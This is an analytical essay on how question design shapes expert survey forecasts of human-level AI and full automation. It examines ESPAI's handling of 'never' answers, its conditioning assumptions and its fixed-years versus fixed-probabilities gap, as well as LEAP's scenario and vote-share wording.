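In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) let respondents type any number of years and decided afterwards which answers meant "never". They surveyed conference attendees in 2018, asking when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that humans are paid to do. They counted any answer above 5,000 years as "never". They took this threshold from Müller and Bostrom, but the list of years in that earlier survey ended at the calendar year 5000, only about 3,000 years away. Some respondents confirmed in the comment box that they had meant "never" by their extreme answers.

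Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 answered "never" at least once. All 15 did so for the 99% scenarios, but only 5 did for AI that can do half of all tasks. This suggests that π depends heavily on how complete the automation has to be, and ESPAI's two definitions require full automation, one of every task and the other of every occupation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues discarded the "never" answers because they could not analyze them numerically, and fitted gamma curves to the rest. This removed 9% of the answers for the 99% scenarios, so the reported median for each is at about the 45th percentile of the original answers, which is a small shift.

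| Survey | How a respondent could answer "never" | What the analysts did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Ticked a box | Left it out of medians and means |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | Typed a very large number | Discarded it |
| ESPAI, 2022 | Typed it | Replaced it with the latest year anyone gave |
| ESPAI, 2023 | Typed it | Replaced it with 100 million years |

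None of these treatments keeps π in the final estimate, and Zhang and colleagues did not ask respondents for it. They suspect that forcing their gamma curves to reach 100% is partly why their pooled curve was steeper than the ones they got from two other methods. That is a plausible explanation for the difference from one of these, a smoothing method that assumes no particular shape, but it can't explain the difference from the other, which averages the heights of the same kind of gamma curve.

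The easiest remedy is to also ask for the probability that the event ever happens. LEAP came close by asking for the probability of AGI before 2100, which the median expert put at 80%. But the remaining 20% covers AGI arriving after 2100 as well as never arriving.

### Assuming that science goes undisturbed

A question can also impose certainty about the world around AI. One example is the "without major negative disruption" instruction in ESPAI's HLMI question, which has the same wording as Müller and Bostrom's. In 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom had asked 35 conference participants to make a weaker assumption, that no global catastrophe halts progress. A war that slowed research for ten years, for example, would be a major disruption but would not halt progress.

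In effect, the wording sets the probability of serious trouble to zero. To remove it, an analyst needs the formula

*F*(*t*) = *s* × *C*(*t*) + (1 − *s*) × *D*(*t*)

where *C*(*t*) is the survey's conditional curve, *s* is the probability that no major disruption happens, and *D*(*t*) is the probability of HLMI by year *t* if one does. The survey supplies only *C*(*t*), so the analyst has to find both *s* and *D*(*t*) somewhere else.

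The next table applies the formula to the 2023 HLMI curve, which reaches 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, with straight lines in between. The disruption probabilities are invented, and each stays constant for the whole period. In the middle column, a disruption halves the chance of HLMI by any given year, and in the last column, it rules HLMI out.

| Chance of a major disruption | 50% year if disruption halves the chance of HLMI | 50% year if disruption rules HLMI out |
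|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2047 | 2047 |
| 10% | 2053 | 2059 |
| 20% | 2059 | 2073 |
| 30% | 2066 | 2092 |

As in the LEAP conversion, the straight lines probably make these dates somewhat too late. Still, a 20% chance of a disruption that halves the prospects of HLMI moves the median about 12 years later, a shift nearly as large as the 13-year drop in researchers' median between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

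Finding a good value for *s* is hard. The XPT's forecasts of catastrophes are the closest match in the main surveys, but science could suffer a major disruption without any catastrophe on that scale. It is also unclear what counts as a major disruption. If governments banned the training of large AI models but left the rest of science alone, one respondent might count that and another might not. They would then be answering different questions, and no single *s* would correct both answers.

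### Does the condition explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL?

Only the HLMI question includes the condition, so it could be one reason HLMI dates are so much earlier than FAOL dates. Grace and colleagues mention this possibility but say they don't know what causes the gap.

The pooled curves from 2023 suggest that the condition of no major disruption to science can't explain much of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. The FAOL curve reaches 20% in 2051, when the HLMI curve is at about 52%. Suppose the condition was the only difference respondents saw between the two questions. Their overall probability for 2051 would then be at least 52% multiplied by the chance of no major disruption by that year, even if a disruption ruled out the machines completely. For the result to be no more than 20%, the chance of no disruption could be at most 38%, so AI researchers would have to see a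 more than 60% chance of disruption. If they saw a 10% chance instead, the FAOL curve should have been at 47% or higher.

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues used the condition for only some respondents, but its results do not isolate the condition's effect. Zhang and colleagues recontacted people from the 2016 ESPAI survey, and the 49 whose answers they could match got the original wording, with the condition. Their pooled 50% year was 2076. A new sample answered without the condition, and its date was 2060. Allowing for disruptions should not bring HLMI closer, but the groups also differed in other ways. The new sample had an easier definition, under which machines need to do only 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid human. The groups also consisted of different people, and one was very small. To measure the effect of the condition, a survey would have to include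 it for a random half of respondents and change nothing else.

### Whether to condition at all

The best argument for the condition is that AI researchers know more about AI than about wars, pandemics or financial crises. With those set aside, their answers are mostly about how hard the technical problem is. The condition also makes survey rounds easier to compare. If a war broke out between two surveys, an unconditional date might move later even though no researcher had changed her mind about AI. And a reader with her own estimate of *s* can put it into the formula, whereas she can't extract the technical forecast from an answer that already combines it with an estimate of *s*.

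The condition that science continues undisturbed makes it more reasonable to assume that HLMI will certainly arrive. ESPAI's question is about feasibility, so slow adoption can't delay HLMI. If science also continues for as long as necessary, HLMI would never arrive mainly if some human task is beyond any machine or if people choose to stop trying. But Müller and Bostrom's respondents made the same assumption about science, and 16.5% of them still said the chance would never reach 90%, so the condition apparently doesn't remove every reason to answer "never".

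The argument against imposing this condition is that people tend to omit it when they quote the result. Müller and Bostrom's own abstract gives a one in two chance of HLMI around 2040 to 2050 without mentioning that the estimate assumes undisturbed science and leaves out everyone who answered "never". Grace and colleagues do better and begin the corresponding sentence of their abstract with "If science continues undisrupted". Other authors then have to keep those words, and they usually quote the conditional HLMI date. AI Impacts looked at 20 papers that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that report a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

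The condition is even harder to track in AI Impacts' merged estimate, which has a 50% year of 2073. The estimate gives equal weight to HLMI answers, which assume undisturbed science, and FAOL answers, which don't. The summary that AI Impacts suggests for general readers omits the assumption, which would be difficult to add because it applies to only half of the estimate. To get a merged date for the real world, an analyst would first have to remove the condition from the HLMI answers, using a value of *s* that the survey didn't collect.

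## How the form of the question moves the date

Two surveys can describe the same event under the same assumptions about the world and still produce different dates, because respondents give years in one and probabilities in the other.

ESPAI uses both forms, and each respondent gets the same one throughout. A random half of the respondents name years for fixed probabilities, and the other half name probabilities for fixed years. Those years are 10, 20 and 50 years ahead for most questions, and 10, 20 and 40 for HLMI. The 40 was a mistake in an early survey, and AI Impacts kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.

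Someone with a settled forecast would describe the same probability curve in either version. If she sees a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years, she answers "20 years" when asked about 50% and "50%" when asked about 20 years. AI Impacts assigns the versions at random, so a large difference between the two halves has to come from the question rather than the people.

### A factor of two

Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, the pooled 50% date for HLMI was 2040 (17 years away) among the 875 respondents who named years. Among the 837 who named probabilities, it was 2057 (34 years away). The headline date of 2047 comes from pooling both groups.

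The raw answers differ by the same factor, so the fitted curves can't be the cause. The table gives the median answers that AI Impacts published.

| Chance of HLMI | Wait, from respondents who named years | Wait, from respondents who named probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| 30% | not asked | 20 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 40 years |
| 90% | 50 years | not reached within 40 years |

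At 20 years, the median chance is 50% in one group and 30% in the other.

The same thing happens with much easier jobs. AI Impacts also asked when machines could fully take over the work of a retail salesperson. People asked for probabilities gave a median of 50% for 2043, so about half of them thought the chance by then was at least 50%. When others were asked for years instead, about 85% of them expected a 50% chance by 2043 or sooner. The median probability for 2073 was 90%, but more than 85% of the people asked for the year with a 90% chance chose one well before 2073.

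The fixed-years version also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that in 2016 the effect appeared in every forecasting question and in the pilot studies. Its regression, which adjusts for region, seniority, gender and citations, implies that people who named years expected HLMI about 29% sooner. Zhang and colleagues found the effect again in 2019. They describe the wait as 57% shorter, but their coefficient of −0.570 is on a logarithmic scale, so it implies a wait 57% as long, or 43% shorter. They also warn that the result would not survive a correction for the number of comparisons they made, though this matters less because three other surveys found an effect in the same direction.

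AI Impacts' headline date in 2023 would have been 2040 if it had used only the fixed-probabilities version of the question, and 2057 if it had used only the fixed-years version. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year drop in the headline date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The drop is still real, because AI Impacts split respondents evenly between the two versions both times. Even the 34-year wait from the fixed-years version in 2023 is shorter than the 37-year wait from both versions combined in 2022.

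Comparisons with other surveys are less safe. Müller and Bostrom used only fixed probabilities, so the form of the question probably explains part of the gap between their median of 2040 and the 2016 ESPAI's date of 2061. Their definition of HLMI was also easier to meet, which must account for some of the gap too.

### What might cause the gap

A number in a question can pull answers towards itself, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Respondents who see 10, 20 and 40 years may take these as a hint about when HLMI is likely to arrive. In that case, a list of 5, 10 and 20 years would produce earlier dates.

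The FAOL answers do not fit this explanation well. In 2023, people who named years gave a median of 70 years for a 50% chance, which is later than the longest period on the fixed-years form. Anchoring on the list should therefore have made the fixed-years group's forecasts earlier. Instead, that group's median chance of FAOL within 50 years was 10%, while a straight line between the first group's medians for a 10% chance (40 years) and a 50% chance (70 years) gives about 23% at 50 years.

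Zhang and colleagues changed the list of years in 2019, though not as an experiment. For milestones such as writing a bestseller, they offered 1, 5 and 10 years instead of the 10, 20 and 50 used in the 2016 survey. Of the 18 milestones in both surveys, 13 moved earlier, one of them by 29 years. Anchoring could explain this, but so could three years of progress in AI. The 2019 survey also used a stricter criterion, that somebody had achieved the milestone and made it public, which should have pushed dates later.

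Among people who answered both surveys and named years both times, the milestone forecasts moved later rather than earlier, which adds to the suspicion about the new list. Zhang and colleagues could not run the same test on people who named probabilities, because the years had changed. The comparison included only 41 people across both versions, so it is at most a hint.

A different explanation is that the fixed-probabilities version asks when the chance will reach 90%, which assumes that it will. Respondents who doubt this may name a year anyway. In the fixed-years version, they can express that doubt by giving a probability below 90% for every year.

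This could account for part of the HLMI gap, but probably not all of it. Suppose people who name years completely ignore the possibility of "never", and their answers follow an exponential curve with a median of 17 years. That curve reaches 75% at 34 years, where the other group gives 50%. Lowering it to 50% would require the probability that HLMI ever arrives to be two thirds. The "never" answers in Müller and Bostrom's survey imply an average for that probability of between 82% and 96%. Even at 82%, the 50% date moves only from 17 years to about 23. The gap for the retail salesperson is even harder to explain this way, because few respondents seem to have doubted that machines would eventually do the job. Over a quarter of those who named probabilities gave 100% for 2073.

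Respondents may also avoid extreme values, writing something like 5% or 90% instead of 0% or 100%. This would make early arrival look likelier and late arrival less certain, so the fixed-years curve should start above the fixed-probabilities curve and end below it. For HLMI, however, it starts below, because the fixed-years group gives 10% at 10 years and the fixed-probabilities group reaches 10% at 5. Many respondents also do write extreme values, as the median chance of FAOL within 10 years was 0%.

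People who name years could also be avoiding extremes, by not writing very long waits, which would bring distant events closer and have little effect on near ones. But the answers already differ by a factor of two at a 10% chance, where the waits are only 5 and 10 years.

None of these explanations fits all the evidence alone, but they could work in combination. ESPAI's random split measures the gap but does not identify its cause, which Zhang and colleagues left to future research. Experiments to investigate it would be cheap. A survey could test anchoring by offering different lists of years to random groups. It could also test whether the form of the question presupposes arrival by asking a random half of respondents for the chance that HLMI ever arrives before they name any years.

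Most respondents may have had no settled forecast to report. Scott Alexander argues in *Through a Glass Darkly* that people who have never thought about a question in quite those terms make up an answer on the spot, so small changes in wording can have large effects. Only 7.6% of ESPAI's respondents in 2023 had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive. A lack of settled forecasts would explain why the form of the question matters so much, but not why naming years always gives the earlier date. If this explanation is right, the gap should be smaller among the respondents who had thought most about when HLMI would arrive, which anyone could check in the published data.

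### The longest year as a soft cap

The last year on the fixed-years form works as a soft cap. In 2023 it was 2063 for HLMI and 2073 for FAOL. Anything later is the analysts' own extrapolation, but unlike with an ordinary date cap, they don't delete or replace later dates.

For HLMI, half of these respondents gave a chance of 50% or less within 40 years, so their personal 50% dates lie at or beyond the longest period on the form. The problem is much worse for FAOL, where the median answer for 50 years was 10% and the 85th percentile was only 60%. Most of the 50% dates in this group therefore come from the gamma curve.

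The 15th percentile for 50 years was 0%, so at least 15% of the group gave FAOL no chance by 2073. Their answers for 10 and 20 years must also have been 0%, since the chance can't fall over time. A gamma curve that stays near zero until 2073 and reaches 50% in 2100 fits three zeros almost perfectly, and so does one that reaches 50% in 3000. There is no good reason to choose one curve over the other based on the fit, so these people's dates depend on where the fitting software happens to stop.

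AI Impacts could reduce the cap's effect by adding 100 and 200 years to the list. But if anchoring affects responses, those numbers might push the answers later, and the new round would not be comparable with the old ones.

### Every task or every occupation

Changing how the event is described moves the date much more than asking for probabilities instead of years. In 2023 the pooled date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, a gap of 69 years. The gap was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 56 in the 2024 round. AI Impacts gave the two questions to different random groups (1,714 people for HLMI and 774 for FAOL in the 2023 analysis), so the gap doesn't mean that any respondent contradicted themselves.

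Respondents put FAOL about two generations after HLMI, and the order of the dates is odder than the size of the gap. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. FAOL should then arrive no later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues make a slightly weaker claim, that reaching HLMI either implies FAOL or suggests that it is close.

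Grace and colleagues mention two possible reasons for the gap. One is that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues undisturbed, but this could explain most of the gap only if researchers thought a major disruption more likely than not.

The questions that come before FAOL are a more plausible explanation. After forecasting four particular jobs, respondents have to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and forecast that too. Someone who picks judges and writes 80 years would contradict herself if she then wrote 25 years for all occupations. People who get the HLMI question don't have to think of the hardest task, and may picture something closer to the average one.

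Some of the changes between surveys are what we'd expect if respondents base their FAOL date on the hardest job they can think of. From 2022 to 2023, among people who named years, the trimmed average wait for the self-chosen last occupation fell by about 32 years (confidence interval 5 to 59), close to the drop of 37.5 years for FAOL. The forecast for truck drivers barely moved. But both dates might also have fallen because researchers became more optimistic about automating difficult work in general. AI Impacts could test this by asking a random half of respondents the occupation questions before the HLMI questions.

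ESPAI also offers a third way to estimate when human-level AI will arrive, and its date is much closer to HLMI's than to FAOL's. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their research area had covered since they started working in it. Extending that rate in a straight line gives a median of 19 years from 2023, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. I'd be wary of using this estimate to choose between the other two, and Grace and colleagues are too. Machines could reach human level in most research areas and still fail at many tasks, and some areas, such as reinforcement learning, are methods that might never need to reach it.

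Readers mostly see the earlier date, since six of the seven citing articles that gave a figure gave only the one for HLMI. AI Impacts prefers a merged estimate partly for this reason. Quoting 2047 alone doesn't misreport the survey, but a reader would not know that a nearly identical question produced a date in the next century.

### Whether resolved forecasts favor one form

If one version produced more accurate forecasts, analysts could use only that one. In 2016 the survey's researchers found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which was more accurate, so they averaged the two. Since then, AI has reached many of the milestones that respondents forecast.

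In 2023, with the help of judges, Alexander graded the 32 tasks from the 2016 survey. On his count, respondents had predicted six tasks too early and six too late. Only one task, beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, was still beyond AI after the year by which respondents had given it a 90% chance. His grades are three years old and will understate what AI can do today.

He apparently used the median answers of people who named years, since his dates are mostly round numbers of years after 2016. The survey's authors also published pooled dates, which combine both versions. For ten of the milestones he counted as reached, both kinds of date are available:

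| Milestone | Reached | Median of years named | Pooled date, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2019.6 |
| Build a video from a new angle | 2021 | 2026 | 2027.6 |
| Write simple Python code | 2021 | 2026 | 2024.2 |
| Sort long lists of numbers | 2022 | 2021 | 2022.2 |
| Answer factual questions | 2022 | 2021 | 2023.2 |
| Transcribe speech | 2022 | 2026 | 2023.8 |
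| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2022 | 2026 | 2025.8 |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2026.0 |
| Explain its moves in a game | 2022 | 2026 | 2026.2 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025.6 |
| **Average error** | | **2.8 years** | **2.8 years** |

The two columns tie, so this test gives no reason to prefer naming years. The test is crude, because the pooled dates also reflect averaged curves and the table leaves out every task that AI had not reached by 2023.

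The 2022 survey gives weak evidence about which form of the question is more accurate. In Alexander's grading, AI reached nine milestones earlier than respondents expected and none later. Three of the nine had already happened when the survey went out. ChatGPT reached another five, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years, about three months after the survey closed. If the years people named were already too late, the fixed-years answers, which tend to be later still, were probably less accurate.

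Graders also disagree about which milestones AI has reached. Zhang and colleagues credited AI with two of the 2016 milestones by January 2022, winning at poker and outperforming professional testers on all Atari games. Alexander accepted poker but not Atari, and added three others from 2021. Respondents in 2016 had expected about four milestones by that date, so they look too optimistic by Zhang's count and about right by Alexander's.

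Other studies of resolved forecasts measure accuracy without comparing the two versions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* summarizes a paper the institute released in September 2025. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three AI tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuaLITY (questions about long texts).

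LEAP's panelists did the same in late 2025. The median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on a set of hard programming problems. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But the set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five. Earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025 and found a better record. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Forecasts were too high for one coding test (88%, against an actual 80.9%) and too low for a cybersecurity test (62%, against an actual 82%). Forecasters badly underestimated the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion when the actual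 figure was $30.4 billion.

In these benchmark questions, people predicted a score for a given date. In the two ESPAI versions, respondents name either years or probabilities, so even perfect benchmark predictions would not show which version produces better forecasts.

### Why early accuracy says little about late dates

Forecasters who agree about AI progress over the next year can still disagree about the next fifty years. For example, two forecasters may expect the same benchmark scores, but one may think those scores are less informative about real work. Half of the forecasters in Epoch AI's review expected HLMI by 2030. Those who expected it later scored slightly better on the 2025 questions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

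In their 2019 data, Zhang and colleagues found no link between how soon respondents expected the milestones and how soon they expected HLMI. Giving more weight to the respondents whose milestone forecasts were most accurate would therefore have no obvious effect on the HLMI date and no obvious justification.

HLMI will eventually give some evidence, but only a single result. The median forecasts for 2043 were 50% from people who named years and 30% from people who named probabilities. If HLMI exists by then, the result favors the 50% forecast by 50 to 30, or about 1.7 to 1, and a reader who began with no preference between the two would end up 63% confident in that forecast. If it doesn't, the result favors the 30% forecast by 70 to 50, or 1.4 to 1, and the same reader would end up 58% confident in that one. Getting this result means waiting twenty years, and the wait for FAOL would be much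 longer.

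## Scenarios whose probabilities must add to 100%

Survey designers can also describe several possible futures for AI and ask each respondent to divide 100% among them, instead of asking when something will arrive. Grace and colleagues do this in ESPAI when they ask how good or bad the long-run effects of HLMI will be. Because the probabilities must add to 100%, the answers depend partly on which futures the designers included.

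### Three futures for 2030

In LEAP's first wave, in summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. The descriptions cover what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more than the professional's salary.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
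| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all that take up to 5 days | AI is at least as good as any human freelancer |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that a mainstream publisher would release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Research | Good literature reviews, few new solutions | Fast but incremental advances, with human assistants | Years of work done in days, weeks or months |
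| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Load one in any US home, as fast as most people | Wash up and fix the plumbing in any home in the world, faster than most people |

On average, experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 14%, and the public gave it 26%.

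*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* mostly reports medians, but it uses averages for these scenarios because medians might not add up to 100%. Suppose three people divide their probability among three scenarios as 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60. The median for each scenario is 30%, for a total of 90%, while each average is a third. However, a few high answers can raise an average. Half of the experts gave the rapid progress scenario a probability between 10% and 30%, but a tenth gave it 50% or more.

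### Nothing below "slow"

A few days after the institute published these results in November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that the list had no option for less progress than "slow". A panelist who expected AI to stall had to assign the probability of a stall to the slow scenario, even if she thought the robots and automated coding in it were far-fetched. The 28% therefore covers both the slow scenario and any outcome with less progress.

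The institute asked which scenario would match best, so the 23% for rapid progress includes worlds that fall short of that scenario but are closer to it than to the others. A world in which AI does years of research in weeks but writes mediocre novels might be closer to "rapid" than to "moderate". The institute's announcement omitted this and reported a 23% chance of a world with Pulitzer-worthy novels and new cancer cures. Anyone drawing a curve of arrival dates would be wrong to use 23% as the chance that AI has all of these abilities by the end of 2030.

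Bouchard also worried that panelists might take such an advanced "slow" scenario as the least that could happen and raise all their expectations. As evidence that the scenario was demanding, Bouchard noted that Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. The Metaculus question had more detailed requirements, though, so the two dates are not quite comparable.

Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that "best matching" already covered futures outside the range and the panelists could understand this. The institute had kept the list short to avoid tiring them, and other LEAP questions covered more extreme outcomes. Some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The report's summary described that scenario as a plateau near current abilities, while Bouchard read it as AGI or close to it. But Murphy agreed that the report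 should have kept the words "best matching" and promised to add them.

Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, also defended the question. He argued that if panelists had found the slow scenario very advanced, they would have given it much more than 28%. Bouchard answered that defenders could also have cited a high figure, as proof that panelists had seen past the wording. Tereick's argument has some merit, since people who thought the slow scenario implausible had little reason to put 72% on two more advanced ones. But it can't show how large the anchoring effect was. The institute would have to give a random half of the panel a list with a lower option to measure that.

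### The pull towards equal shares

More general research on probability judgments also suggests that the choice of scenarios to list affects the answers. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that when people divide probability among listed options, their answers drift towards equal shares, an effect they called partition dependence. They attributed it to people starting from an even split and adjusting it too little. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

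A simple model of this is

*p* = (1 − λ)*q* + λ/*k*

where *q* is what the respondent really believes, *k* is the number of options and *p* is the answer she gives. The strength of the pull, λ, runs from 0 (no effect) to 1 (an even split regardless of belief). If λ is the same for everyone, the formula also works for averages.

Suppose λ is 0.3. With three options, the 23% for rapid progress then corresponds to a belief of (23% − 10%) / 0.7, or 18.6%. Now add a fourth option, "less progress than slow". An equal share is now 25% instead of 33.3%, and the answer for rapid progress becomes

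0.7 × 18.6% + 0.3 × 25% = 20.5%.

Nobody's beliefs have changed, but the figure has dropped by 2.5 points. For any λ, the drop is λ(1/3 − 1/4), or λ/12.

| λ | Belief behind the 23% for "rapid" | "Rapid" with a fourth option | "Slow" and "less than slow" together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 23% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 21.9% | 22.2% | 29.7% |
| 0.3 | 18.6% | 20.5% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 12.7% | 18.8% | 36.3% |

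In this model, the missing option affects the 28% twice as much as the 23%. A survey designer could also shift the answers the other way by adding a "more progress than rapid" option. With λ at 0.3, the combined share for rapid progress or more would then be 28%.

The published answers only put upper limits on λ. Under the model, nobody gives an option less than λ/*k*. A quarter of the experts gave rapid progress 10% or less, so their λ can't be above 0.3. A quarter of the superforecasters gave it 5% or less, so theirs can't be above 0.15. The public's average of 26% is the closest to an even third, as we'd expect if people who know less about AI are pulled more strongly toward an even split. The average could also reflect what the public believes, although on most LEAP questions the public expects less progress than experts do.

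The model assumes that the list doesn't affect what people believe. If Bouchard is right about anchoring, a lower option would change *q* as well, and the figure for rapid progress could fall by more than λ/12.

### Forecasting a vote

The other criticism would apply even to a perfect list of scenarios. The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, when it plans to survey them again. An expert who answered 23% for "rapid" was predicting that scenario's share of the vote. Bouchard compared this with an election forecast, where a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have a much higher than 55% chance of winning.

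*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, explains the problem. The institute had asked what share of votes each scenario would get. A footnote in its report described the answers as the probability that panelists would choose a scenario, but the main text presented them as the probability that the scenario would happen.

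These can be very different numbers. Take an expert who sees a 10% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose it anyway, because people disagree about what AI can do. The average share she expects is

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5%.

| What she might report | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Chance that progress is rapid | 10% |
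| Chance that "rapid" gets the most votes | 10% |
| Average share of votes for "rapid" | 21.5% |
| Median share of votes for "rapid" | 15% |

Even if a panelist understands the question perfectly, her best answer depends on how the institute scores it. LEAP scores single-number forecasts by their squared error, so she should give the mean of her probability distribution. If LEAP used the absolute error, she should give the median. As titotal points out, few panelists are likely to do this calculation in the middle of a long survey.

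To go from a vote share back to a belief, let *a* be the share who would choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and *b* the share who would choose it if progress isn't. For an expected share *v*, the chance of rapid progress is

*p* = (*v* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

| *a* | *b* | Chance of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 5% | 21% |
| 80% | 15% | 12% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

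According to titotal, an expert's forecast of the panel's verdict matches her own belief only if she is sure that the panel will judge correctly. A forecast of vote shares also matches her belief if the panelists' errors cancel out. For example, if she gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 80% of panelists to choose it if it happens and 5% to choose it if it doesn't, the expected vote share is exactly 20%. But when rapid progress is unlikely, panelists have more chances to choose it wrongly than to miss it, so its vote share will tend to be too high.

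If the mistaken votes are spread evenly over the three scenarios, the calculation is the same as for partition dependence, with λ as the share of panelists who vote at random. The two effects can combine. An expert who believes the chance of rapid progress is about 12% would answer 23% if she expected 30% of the panel to vote at random and her own answer also showed partition dependence with a λ of 0.3.

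All of this assumes that panelists answered the question as written, but at least one didn't. David Mathers, one of the forecasters, said he thought it was about the chance that a scenario would get the most votes, and he considered his mistake decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful. If most panelists gave the chance of rapid progress, the original report was roughly right by accident. The institute did drop another question, about AI in school classrooms, because forecasters had interpreted it in opposing ways.

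### What the institute defended and what it changed

Ezra Karger, another of the report's authors, gave titotal several reasons for asking about votes. The institute wants to check its panelists' accuracy, and it can count votes in 2030 even if people still disagree about whether progress was rapid. He also said that a stubborn expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still make a useful forecast of what his peers will say.

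This is a good reason to ask about votes, but titotal replied that a single number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. An expert might answer 50% because she sees even odds of rapid progress and trusts the panel to recognize it, or because she thinks half the panel will choose "rapid" whatever happens.

Karger also argued that the error had little effect on the report, since each of its five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. Titotal agreed, but noted that only a handful of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and that readers often quote single results.

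By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the report and its announcement. In the new wording, the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" the rapid scenario is the closest match. This is accurate, but it no longer gives the probability experts assign to rapid progress. To get that probability, titotal suggested asking panelists directly how likely each scenario is, then asking separately what they expect the panel to say.

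The Forecasting Research Institute has since reported probabilities for similar scenarios. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, its summary of a 2026 paper of the same name by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, economists gave a 47% chance that moderate progress would be the closest match in 2030 and a 14% chance that rapid progress would be. The 14% is 9 points below LEAP's 23%, but different people answered at a later date, so the wording may not be the reason for the gap.

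### A scale with more room at both ends

LEAP's first wave also included a question with a much wider range of outcomes. It used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Panelists gave the probability that AI would reach each level from 5 to 10 by the end of 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in the spring of 2026, in the same wave as its question about the year of AGI. The figures below for levels 5 to 7 were calculated by subtracting the institute's published averages for the higher levels from 100%.

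| Level | Comparable to | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | Windshield wipers, the VCR, credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9 | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Someone who expects AI to stall can choose a low level here. The institute asked for probabilities rather than votes, but it did not score the answers because it considers the question inherently subjective. It offered prizes for the best explanations instead.

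The answers still depend on how the scale is divided. With six levels and a λ of 0.3, the experts' 11% for level 10 corresponds to a belief of 8.6%. Their combined 35% for levels 9 and 10 is close to the underlying belief, because an even split would give two of the six options a third of the probability. But if the institute merged the three lowest levels into one, the same beliefs would produce 40% for levels 9 and 10.

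Changes over time are safer to interpret, because the same levels were used both times. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. A constant pull towards equal shares would understate these rises. If λ were 0.3, the experts' rise of 0.20 would reflect a real change of about 0.29.

The level each person considers most likely is even more reliable. The model shrinks everyone's beliefs by the same factor and adds the same amount to every option, so the order of the options doesn't change. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters moved from level 7 to level 8.

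## Fitting a curve to each answer and combining the curves

ESPAI's respondents give three pairs of numbers and never see the curves that analysts fit to their answers and then average. In 2024 Tom Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts to find out how much the fitting and averaging affect the result. He found that the choice of curve matters very little, but the choice of average matters a good deal for the early and late dates. He also merged the HLMI and FAOL answers, which had the largest effect on the 50% year.

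### Two parameters for three answers

An analyst who looks at only one version of one question doesn't need curves, and Adamczewski thinks it may be better to report the raw answers in that case. Analysts need curves to combine answers that have no year or probability in common, such as those from the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities versions. The calendar years also differ between survey rounds, since "within 20 years" meant 2042 in the 2022 survey and 2043 in the next one.

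The original analysts chose gamma curves without giving a reason, and Adamczewski knows of no strong one. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale θ, and the probability it assigns to an arrival *t* years from now is proportional to

*t*^(*k* − 1) × *e*^(−*t*/θ).

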